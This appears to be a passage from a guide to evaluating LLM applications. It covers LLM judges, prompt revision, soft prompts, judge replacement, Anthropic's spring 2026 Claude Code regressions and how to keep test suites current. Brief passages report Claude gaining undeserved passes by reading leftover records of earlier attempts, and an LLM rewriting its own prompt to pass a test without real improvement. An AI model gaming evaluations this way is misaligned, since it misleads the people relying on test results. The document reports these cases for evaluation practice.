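This doesn't require the judges to read more accurately. Suppose one judge often answers "no" to a question about smooth transitions and another almost never does. If those answers barely help predict the human score, the trees will learn not to use them. The judges will still disagree about transitions, but their disagreement will no longer affect the score.

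The trees also predict a score near the human average when the answers contain little useful information. If the answers were useless, the trees would give every summary the same score, and agreement would be a perfect 1.0. Nguyen and Ghose acknowledge that their measure doesn't correct for chance and that readers should consider it together with accuracy. Predicting scores near the average could also matter at a fixed threshold, since a summary that people rate 4.3 might get 3.9 and fail.

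The accuracy comparison gives the pipeline an advantage, because its trees were trained on human scores and the single prompt was not. Training a similar model on the judges' 1-to-5 scores would show how much of the gain comes from the questions. The study also covers only one dataset and one task, so a team should repeat the test on its own outputs.

CheckEval's evidence for the questions is somewhat weaker than its summary suggests. The summary reports that agreement between judges rose by 0.45 on average. Across all 12 models, the rise over 1-to-5 scoring is 0.39 on both datasets when measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The rise is smaller when measured by kappa, and is only 0.11 on the second dataset, which contains chatbot conversations.

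Judges can also agree while applying the wrong standard. When an LLM wrote the questions in Asgari and colleagues' study, the three judges again gave similar results, but they passed at most 4.2% of the correct reports. The questions checked for things the task didn't require, such as advice on how to fix each problem. A checklist can make it safer to switch judges, but only a person who knows the task can tell whether its questions are right. All three judges were Claude models, so judges from different companies may agree less.

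### PromptOps: revising the judge as feedback arrives

Even with the same judge model, a prompt that once matched the experts may stop matching them. Researchers in Dresden and at the Otto retail group published two papers about this in November 2026. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, propose revising the judge's prompt repeatedly. Their system has four parts:

- The controller decides when to revise, either on a schedule or when recent errors exceed a limit.
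- The dispatcher picks one or more revision methods.
- The sample selector picks the graded examples to learn from.
- The optimizer writes new versions of the prompt and tests them.

They compared five optimizers. GEPA has an LLM reflect on the judge's mistakes and rewrite the prompt. SIMBA adds rules and worked examples. Rubric Synthesis asks a stronger model for twelve new rubrics, then keeps the single best rubric among those twelve and the current one. The other two search for the most useful set of examples.

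The data came from conversations between customers and an online shop's chatbot. Three people had scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the judge's task was to match their average. Each test ran through 500 replies, normally with revisions after replies 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. In some tests, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high- and low-scoring replies after reply 214.

The table shows the average error of GPT-5.4 nano on one kind of stream, with the difference from an unrevised prompt in brackets. The figures are medians of three runs.

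| Replies | Rubric Synthesis | GEPA, then a search for examples |
|---|---|---|
| 164–214, before the change | 0.36 (55% lower) | 0.37 (57% lower) |
| 215–265, after the change | 1.10 (78% higher) | 0.58 (14% lower) |
| 266–417, after the next revision | 1.33 (106% higher) | 0.51 (24% lower) |
| 418–500, after the last revision | 0.44 (36% lower) | 0.52 (19% lower) |

Rubric Synthesis had fitted the prompt to the old mix so closely that, after the mix changed, the prompt did much worse than the original. The next revision made it worse still, possibly because the optimizer wrote new rubrics using replies 164 to 265 but chose among them by their results on replies 96 to 163, which all came from before the change. A rubric suited to the new mix therefore had little chance of being chosen. A team that automates revision should test candidates on recent examples as well as old ones.

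No optimizer was best for both judges the researchers tried, and using more tokens didn't reliably help. With the open model Gemma 4, a medium version of SIMBA used about 18.7 million tokens to reach an average error of 0.50 on streams without a change. The large version used 26.3 million and did no better.

Revising whenever the average error over 20 replies reached 0.4 worked better than revising on the schedule. It lowered the overall error from 0.53 to 0.47 for Rubric Synthesis and from 0.59 to 0.49 for GEPA. But the error was usually above 0.4, so this rule triggered many revisions, and the improvement may come more from the number of revisions than from their timing.

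The unrevised prompt was also a weak baseline. An LLM had written it, and it told the judge to score replies "relative to the others", although the judge saw only one reply at a time. Some of the improvement could have come from fixing that mistake. The system also immediately received three people's scores for every reply, while most teams get occasional complaints, often days later.

More importantly, the experiment changed the mix of replies but kept the graders' standard the same. Criteria drift, where the standard itself changes, is harder to handle. If the refund assistant's support lead starts requiring refusals to name the relevant rule, PromptOps will keep favouring prompts that follow the old standard until the lead regrades the earlier refusals that PromptOps uses for testing.

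### Soft prompts: a standard stored as numbers

The second paper trains part of the judge's input. An LLM converts each token of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. Soft prompt tuning places extra vectors in front of the text and adjusts their values until the model's answers match the training labels. The model itself doesn't change. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, used 32 such vectors, so the judge received

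(p₁, …, p₃₂, e₁, …, eₙ)

where the p's are the trainable vectors and the e's represent the rubric and the reply. Training minimizes −log P(y), where P(y) is the probability the judge gives to the human score y. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers each, this means adjusting about 131,000 numbers instead of 8 billion.

The researchers trained on 9,615 chatbot replies and tested on 1,941 others. Three people had scored each reply for bias, toxicity and personalization. Soft prompts improved all four small judge models' agreement with these scores on all three qualities. On each quality, Qwen 3.5 9B with soft prompts agreed with people more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did.

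However, many of the starting points were very poor. Llama 3.1 8B partly reversed the toxicity scale, on which 5 means harmless. Its Krippendorff's alpha was −0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Replacing the short rubric with the graders' full written guidelines raised this to 0.64, and soft prompts raised it to about 0.75. The full guidelines therefore produced about nine tenths of the improvement without any training. The two GPT models received only the short rubric, so the comparison doesn't show how they would do with the full guidelines.

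The researchers also tried two ways of initializing the vectors and reported whichever did better on the test set, which makes the best results slightly optimistic. Qwen 3.5 9B gave nearly the same results when they retrained it with different random seeds, but one setup with the smallest Llama model was unstable. The toxicity prompts also helped on a different dataset, ToxiGen, though agreement was lower there, with an alpha of 0.62 for Qwen 3.5 9B and 0.41 for Llama 3.1 8B.

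Qwen 3.5 9B did just as well when the researchers removed the written rubric and left only the vectors, so the standard can end up in numbers that no expert can read or correct. The researchers didn't test whether a soft prompt works with another judge model, so a team that changes models can keep its graded examples but should expect to train a new soft prompt.

### Whether to edit, optimize or train

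If the expert can say what has changed, the simplest response is to edit the judge's prompt by hand. For example, "A refusal must name the relevant rule" adds only one line, which the expert can check. The Llama result also suggests giving the judge the human graders' instructions before trying anything more complicated.

Automatic optimization makes sense when the judge keeps disagreeing with the expert and nobody can explain why. It needs labels, but not necessarily many. In Asgari and colleagues' study, an LLM revised its own poor checklist after seeing 36 labelled reports. The share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to over 80%, and the revised checklist still caught every fault the original had caught.

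Asking an LLM to improve a checklist without giving it labels is risky. When Opus reviewed hand-written questions for gaps and ambiguity over four rounds, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6–11%. Opus had added requirements based on its own standard for a good report. Across all such reviews, the LLMs deleted 186 questions, including 78 that had each caught a fault no other question caught.

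Asgari and colleagues recommend reviewing each change to a checklist separately, as programmers review changes to code. Their best procedure rejects new questions that fail a correct output in the labelled set, and doesn't let an LLM delete or rewrite questions that came from people or labels. It kept nine of ten checklists within five points of their original quality.

Training a judge is worth considering when a team has thousands of labels, a stable standard and enough traffic to justify running its own small model, but it also brings continuing work. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, found that judges trained on answers from weaker models did worse on answers from stronger ones. Outdated training data was part of the problem, because retraining on the stronger models' answers helped, though those models' mistakes may also be harder to spot.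 The judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training. The models in the study are now old, but a team that trains a judge should still test it again whenever the pipeline gets a new model.

### Learning the graders' habits

All these methods can fit a judge to the habits of a few people. If three graders dislike long replies, a judge trained on their scores may learn to fail long replies, even if the written guidelines don't mention length. Its agreement with human graders will still look high, because the same three people also graded the test set.

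Graders also overlook things that their guidelines require. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, 2025) found that checklist questions with little relation to human scores often matched criteria that people had written, which suggests that the graders were inconsistent. Nguyen and Ghose's trees would give such a question little weight, even one about something as serious as an invented fact.

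A team can check for this problem by having someone who graded none of the training examples grade part of the final test. It should also ask the expert about each question to which a trained model gives no weight. The team should check rules that must always hold, such as the legal limit on refunds, separately from the learned score.

### How to replace a judge

A newer or larger model isn't always a better judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive MiniMax models on four sets of human judgments and found no reliable improvement from any release to the next. In the Qwen3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model was slightly less accurate than the 1.7-billion-parameter one on two of the four sets.

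A team should therefore run the old and new judges on the same expert-labelled outputs before switching:

1. Check that the labels still reflect the expert's current standard.
2. Adapt the prompt to the new model using one part of the labelled set, and keep the rest for the comparison. Otherwise the old judge has an advantage, because the team tuned the prompt for it.
3. Run both judges on the remaining outputs, and count unreadable answers separately.
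4. Compare sensitivity and specificity, then read the outputs on which the judges differ.
5. If the new judge is acceptable, rerun it on stored outputs from earlier versions, so that the team can compare old and new pass rates.

Suppose the support lead has graded 200 replies, 140 good and 60 bad:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies passed | 133 (95%) | 119 (85%) |
| Bad replies failed | 42 (70%) | 54 (90%) |
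| Raw agreement with the lead | 87.5% | 86.5% |
| Pass rate | 75.5% | 62.5% |

Raw agreement hardly differs, but the judges make opposite kinds of error. The new judge catches 12 more bad replies and wrongly flags 14 more good ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to flagged replies, as with SPADE's assertions. Without this comparison, the team would see the pass rate fall by 13 points and might look for a fault in an assistant that hasn't changed.

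The team can use McNemar's test to check whether a difference between the judges could be due to chance. The test uses only the replies on which the judges disagree. Suppose the new judge catches 14 bad replies that the old one missed, and misses 2 that the old one caught. If the judges were equally good at catching bad replies, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

Judges that give scores can change in other ways. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, so newer judges aren't always stricter. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written comments still discussed each proposal's details, so someone who read only the comments would not have noticed the problem.

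They propose a test of about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of examples, with a different response to each problem:

| Result with the new judge | Response |
|---|---|
| It gives most outputs the same score, or barely separates good from bad | Don't use it |
| It ranks outputs differently, by more than repeated runs of one version do | Rescore everything or keep the old judge |
| It keeps the order but is stricter or more lenient | Convert its scores to the old scale |

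The researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing some of their data, so the cut-offs are a starting point. A small test set can also understate the effect of changing models. When the researchers replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the two versions put proposals on different sides of the threshold in 12.5% of 48 test cases, but in 33% of a larger set. Converting the scores reduced the larger set's figure to 19%.

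Providers sometimes change the judge model without telling their customers. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) detects this by mixing a fixed set of human-labelled examples into the judge's normal work. The product can't affect these examples, so if their scores shift, the judge must have changed. An ordinary significance test is unreliable when repeated after every new result, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. In Li's experiments, repeated testing gave false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

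Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1, and if the judge hasn't changed, no betting strategy can be expected to increase it. The probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however often the team checks. With α = 0.05, the team would raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20. If it monitors several scores, it would use a higher limit. The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs.

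Because the human labels are fixed, this method can't detect a change in the expert's standard. To check for one, the support lead can occasionally regrade some of the examples without seeing the earlier grades. If the lead reverses several grades for the same new reason, the team should update the labels before adjusting the judge.

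## Claude Code: what a test suite missed, and how suites are kept current

A test suite with sound judges and labels can still miss a new fault because nobody has written a test for it. This happened to Anthropic in spring 2026 with Claude Code, the coding agent it released in February 2025. Claude Code works in a developer's terminal, where it reads and edits files and runs commands.

### The case for doing without evals

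In 2025, people began to cite Claude Code's success as an argument against evals. In his interview with Husain and Shankar in Lenny's Newsletter, Lenny Rachitsky recalled one of the product's lead engineers saying on a podcast that the team did no evals and went by "vibes", meaning how the product felt in use.

Boris Cherny, the lead engineer, made a narrower claim in Latent Space's *Claude Code*, an interview from that year. The team had compared ways for the agent to find relevant code, and he said ordinary search commands worked far better than a prebuilt index. He based this on "mostly vibes", along with some internal benchmarks. He was describing only that decision, though Rachitsky may have had another interview in mind.

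There are good reasons to work this way on a coding agent. Its developers are expert users who rely on it all day, so they can tell good code from bad and notice a bad change quickly. Much of its output is easy to check by running tests. Development is also fast. Cherny asks Claude Code for three prototypes of a feature and tries each one, and writing a formal test for a prototype that lasts a day would be wasted work. Anthropic notes in its January 2026 guide to evals that early changes tend to have effects large enough to see without statistics.

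Shankar replied that the team was relying on evals done elsewhere, because colleagues at Anthropic had already tested the underlying models on many coding benchmarks. She also guessed that the team monitored usage and followed up on faults that employees noticed, which she counts as a form of error analysis.

The benchmarks matter, but they test the model, and the faults of spring 2026 came from the software around it. Shankar's guess about monitoring supports her case only if evals are defined so broadly that any careful attention to a product counts, and nobody opposes evals in that sense. Employees' daily use isn't a repeatable measurement, because nobody can put this month's version through the same use that produced last month's impressions.

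Husain's objection is more useful to other teams. People who develop a coding agent are experts in its domain, which is rarely true of people who develop, say, medical software. He also warns that many teams who claim to use their own product don't use it enough to find its faults.

Anthropic's accounts partly support the story about vibes. According to its January guide, Claude Code began with fast changes based on feedback from employees and users. The team later added evals, first for narrow qualities such as concision and file editing, then for more complex ones such as over-engineering. Thariq Shihipar told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that early decisions about tools relied heavily on employees' use because there were fewer evals. Neither account dates the first evals, so the story may already have been out of date when Rachitsky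 repeated it.

### Three faults in spring 2026

In March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code had become less intelligent. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, the company traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Models affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April (34 days) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less capable answers |
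| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April (15 days) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April (4 days) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

The effort setting controls how long the model reasons. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's evals, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default. The evals did show the small drop in capability, although InfoQ (2026) lists the change among the faults they failed to catch. The evals couldn't show whether users would rather wait for a better answer.

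Usage data didn't answer that question either. Most users stayed on medium after Anthropic made the effort setting more visible, but they may not have preferred it, since people often leave a default alone. Anthropic restored high effort as the default only after more customers complained.

The reasoning bug came from an attempt to save money. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new request, so the model can see why it made each edit. If a user left a session idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block on every turn for the rest of the session. Anthropic believes this also used up customers' usage limits faster, because the shortened history no longer matched the copy stored on its servers for cheap reuse.

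The bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and employees' own use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most terminal sessions, so testing the public version didn't reveal it either. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

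Anthropic's January guide recommends starting every test run in a clean environment. This keeps leftover files from distorting results, but a suite built that way contains no idle sessions unless someone adds them. A regression test for this bug could be ordinary code that starts a session, moves a simulated clock forward by 61 minutes and sends three messages. The third request should still contain the reasoning from the first two, but with the bug it would contain only the latest block.

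Anthropic meant the length limit to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. It allowed 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing and a set of evals showed no problem. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of evals to measure the effect of removing individual lines from the system prompt. One eval showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit.

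A drop that small is easy to miss. In a suite of 100 tasks run once, a three-point drop is three more failures. If a pass rate falls from 80% to 77%, a team could need about 2,900 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some of Claude Code's earliest evals measured concision, so shorter replies may have raised those scores.

### How the complaints helped

Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March but couldn't at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

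The number of complaints in a given week is a poor guide to whether a fault is still present. Nolan (2026) reported the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on 14 April, after Anthropic had fixed two of the faults and before it introduced the length limit. Some users may still have had the older version, and others were probably describing the previous weeks.

Detailed reports were more useful. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback from inside the program or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. Stella Laurenzo, an outside developer, published an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints reflected real problems, although the models themselves had not caused them.

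Anthropic promised several changes:

- More employees will use the same version as the public.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evals on each model, and the team will keep measuring the effect of individual lines.
- Changes that might make the agent less capable will get broader evals, a longer trial period and a gradual release.
- The automated code reviewer will see related code from other repositories. When Anthropic gave it that code and reran it on the faulty changes, Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

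Gradual release helps the team tell overlapping faults apart. If a random tenth of users get a change first, the team can compare their complaints with everyone else's. Having employees use the public version is sensible, but it would probably not have exposed the reasoning bug, because Anthropic's tests of that version missed it.

The case doesn't favour either side of the 2025 dispute. Expert developers who used their own product every day missed the reasoning bug and the effect of the length limit, and so did the evals they ran. The broader evals found that effect only after Anthropic had released the limit.

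### Capability and regression tests

Anthropic's January guide, written before these faults, suggests looking for real failures to test in the bug tracker, the support queue and the checks a team already does by hand before a release. It recommends starting with the failures that affect users most.

The guide also keeps regression tests apart from capability tests, which cover new abilities, because mixing them makes the score hard to interpret. Suppose a suite has 50 tests of each kind, and the pipeline passes 10 capability tests and all 50 regression tests. A new version passes 15 capability tests and 45 regression tests. The total is 60 both times, although the new version fails five regression tests that used to pass.

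If the best models fail a capability test in all of 100 attempts, Anthropic considers the test more likely to be broken than too hard. It recommends writing a reference solution for each test to show that the task is possible and that the graders accept a correct answer.

Reading transcripts, Anthropic's word for traces, can also reveal unfair graders. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found tasks that told the agent to reach a certain score but passed it only if it exceeded that score. Models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. In a simulated airline task, the grader failed Opus 4.5 because it had found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result. The airline should decide whether that counts as a failure, and the test should reflect that decision.

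Passes can be undeserved too. In some of Anthropic's internal evals, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading records of earlier attempts that had not been cleared from the test environment.

### How often a test must pass

The guide defines two measures for repeated runs. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then over k attempts

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

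pass^k = pᵏ

Here pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. With p = 0.75 and k = 3, pass@k is 98% and pass^k is 42%, the refund assistant's figures from the first section. Pass^k is the right metric for the refund assistant, while pass@k suits a tool that proposes several solutions and lets the user pick one that works.

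These formulas apply to one task at a time. A suite's average success rate isn't enough, because the result also depends on how success varies between tasks:

| Tasks in the suite | Average success | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 75% of the time | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| Half always succeed, half succeed 50% of the time | 75% | 94% | 56% |

A team deciding whether to move a test to the regression suite also needs more runs than it might expect. If the test passes 20 times out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 60 passes in a row, that upper limit falls to about 5%.

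In a large test suite, at least one test will often fail even if each test is reliable. If each of 100 regression tests independently passes 99% of the time, all of them pass in only 37% of runs. A team that blocks a change whenever any test fails would reject most harmless changes, so it should rerun failed tests before looking for a cause.

The *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide* for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, gives each test one of three labels: always passes, usually passes or usually fails. New tests shouldn't start with the "always passes" label, and developers promote them after collecting results from nightly runs.

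Teams can also downgrade a test. The developer NTaylorMullen proposed changing one from "always passes" to "usually passes" because the agent's behaviour varied between runs. The change avoids needless alarms while keeping the results on record. But a test may have become unreliable because the agent got worse, so a team should compare the old and new pass rates before relaxing the label.

### Google's tests of single behaviours

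In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026), Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman recommend testing small, observable actions. When an agent's score on a large benchmark falls by a few points, developers can't easily tell why. The agent may have guessed at an ambiguous request, forgotten to run the tests or invented a command. A behavioural eval checks for one such mistake at a time.

Their example test asks an agent for the weather in Mountain View, California, and passes if the agent calls its web search tool. A failure indicates that the agent answered from memory. However, an agent also passes if it searches and then reports the wrong temperature, or if it searches before every answer. The suite therefore also needs a check on the reply and a question that doesn't require a search.

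Mullen and Gunderman suggest starting with one recent mistake. If there is only one good way to do the task, the test can require a particular action. For more complex tasks, they prefer to judge the outcome, with an LLM judge if necessary. They advise against blocking code changes based on single runs, and track pass rates over large batches instead.

They side with Claude Code's early practice on when to begin evals, and see no sense in running them until the agent is good enough for its developers to use on its own code. After that, a suite mainly serves to show that a change hasn't made the agent worse. This order suits coding agents for the reasons Husain gives, but the shop's developers could use their refund assistant every day and still not know whether it applied the policy correctly.

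### Changing a refund window from 60 days to 30

When a requirement changes, some of the suite's test cases become wrong. Suppose the shop cuts its refund window for clothing from 60 days to 30 for orders placed on or after 1 June. The suite has 60 clothing cases: 20 in which the customer writes within 30 days of ordering, 20 after 31 to 60 days, and 20 later. The assistant handles 19 cases in each group correctly, so it passes 95% of the tests.

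The team moves the orders in these cases to dates after 1 June and corrects the expected answers. Customers who write after 31 to 60 days should now get a refusal. An assistant that still follows the old policy gets only 1 of those 20 cases right, and its pass rate falls to 39 out of 60, or 65%. On a chart that joined the two pass rates, quality would appear to collapse, although the assistant hasn't changed.

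The team has to go through each part of the suite:

| Part of the suite | What to do |
|---|---|
| Customer writes on day 10 | Keep the refund, but change the deadline in the expected answer |
| Customer writes on day 45 | Change the expected answer from refund to refusal |
| Customer writes on day 75 | Keep the refusal, but change the reason to the 30-day limit |
| Cases at the old limit, days 60 and 61 | Keep for orders placed before June, and add days 30 and 31 for newer ones |
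| Customer writes on day 45 about an order from May | Add, with a refund as the expected answer |
| Assertion in code that compares the date with 60 days | Look up the limit that applies to the order date |
| Example in the judge's prompt that fails a reply for saying 30 days | Replace |
| Expert's labels on whether old replies gave the right deadline | Keep, together with the policy that applied at the time |
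| Expert's labels on tone | Keep |

The deadline judge described earlier receives the policy with each reply, so its criterion can stay the same. The example in its prompt needs to change because it marks "30 days" as wrong, which may lead the judge to fail correct replies. The expert's old labels remain valid as long as each record includes the 60-day policy. Without that policy, a judge tuned on those labels would learn the old limit.

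The last order under the old rule was placed on 31 May and reaches day 60 on 30 July. After that, the team can retire the cases in which an older order still qualifies for a refund. It should archive them rather than delete them, so that it can still explain old scores.

The change also unbalances the suite. An assistant that refused every refund would have passed 20 of the 60 cases before the change and would now pass 40. The team should add more cases in which the customer is entitled to a refund, including some close to the new limit.

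The team should compare two versions of the assistant on the same version of the test set, as Langfuse, which makes tools for LLM developers, recommends. In *Data, Golden Sets, and Baselines*, saiprapul suggests reviewing the test set every quarter and after a policy change, but warns that constant revision leaves no baseline to compare against. When a policy change makes an expected answer wrong, the team should correct it that day rather than wait for the next review.

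Requirements can also loosen. The Claude Code team found that some instructions in its system prompt, such as always checking a user interface change by running the program, were right only about 90% of the time. A user who asks for a small wording change may just want a quick fix. The team has since used evals to cut the prompt by 80% for its newest models. A team that has derived tests from instructions like these needs to review the tests when it removes the instructions.

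### Saturated tests and tuning to the suite

A capability suite becomes saturated when the pipeline passes every solvable task. The suite can still detect regressions, but it can no longer show improvement. Progress also looks slower as the score approaches its maximum. Going from 98 to 99 passes out of 100 halves the failures but raises the score by only one point.

This can mislead a team choosing a model. Qodo, a code review startup, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its tests had the model write code in a single step and didn't show the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built new tests for longer tasks. A team in this position should add harder tasks and keep the old ones as regression tests.

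Scores can also rise because the team has fitted the pipeline to its tests. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, each of which has an 80% chance of passing any given test. On a suite of 100 tests, the best of the 20 will typically score about 87% by luck alone. On new tests, that prompt will score about 80%.

This risk grows when a program does the tuning. Mullen and Gunderman describe a loop in which an LLM rewrites its own system prompt until a failing test passes, while the other tests check for new faults. Those tests catch faults only in the behaviour they cover, and the LLM may pass the failing test by adding an instruction that doesn't help with other cases. The team should keep some cases out of the loop and use them only to decide whether to release the result. It needs new cases once it has used these for many decisions.

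A suite can also miss what users do because its inputs are too tidy. In *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026), a talk at Anthropic's developer conference, Replit's head of AI, Michele Catasta, presents this as a common problem, saying that most teams' evals don't predict how a model will perform in production. Replit's own benchmark tests whether the apps its agent builds work.

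### Bringing in feedback from production

A team can't rerun everything its users do after each change. *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025), on Husain's site hamel.dev, recommends two sets of data. The team runs a small, carefully chosen set, often of 100 or more examples, on every code change and checks the results mostly with assertions. It also samples live traces and grades them, often with an LLM judge, since live traffic has no reference answers. When the team finds a new kind of failure in the live sample, it adds examples of that failure to the smaller set.

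In another conference talk, Anthropic's *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (2026), engineers at the video-editing company Descript describe replaying users' real projects to measure quality, cost and speed within six hours of a model change. Signs of user dissatisfaction help them decide what to work on next.

The Claude Code team now works similarly. Cat Wu, who leads its product work, told Willison in July 2026 that the team ranks problems from user feedback and builds evals for them one by one. For example, users dislike it when the agent tells them to go to sleep, or when it stops after two of five parts to ask whether it should continue. When a code change causes an incident, the team also adds that change to a test set for its automated reviewer. Wu said coverage was incomplete and the team still lacked full confidence that a prompt change would improve the product.

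Ranking problems by complaints can miss minor ones, because feedback is sparse and favours severe problems. Users may never notice that an assistant often gives slightly worse answers, or may notice but not report it. Reading a random sample of traces can help the team find such faults.

*Eval Theatre* (Steve, 2026), a blog post on test suites that never affect a decision, proposes checking whether a suite is useful by putting an old, fixed fault back into a copy of the product and rerunning the tests. The Claude Code team could restore the length limit and see whether the score falls. Because the original drop was only about 3%, the team would also learn how many runs its suite needs to detect a drop of that size.
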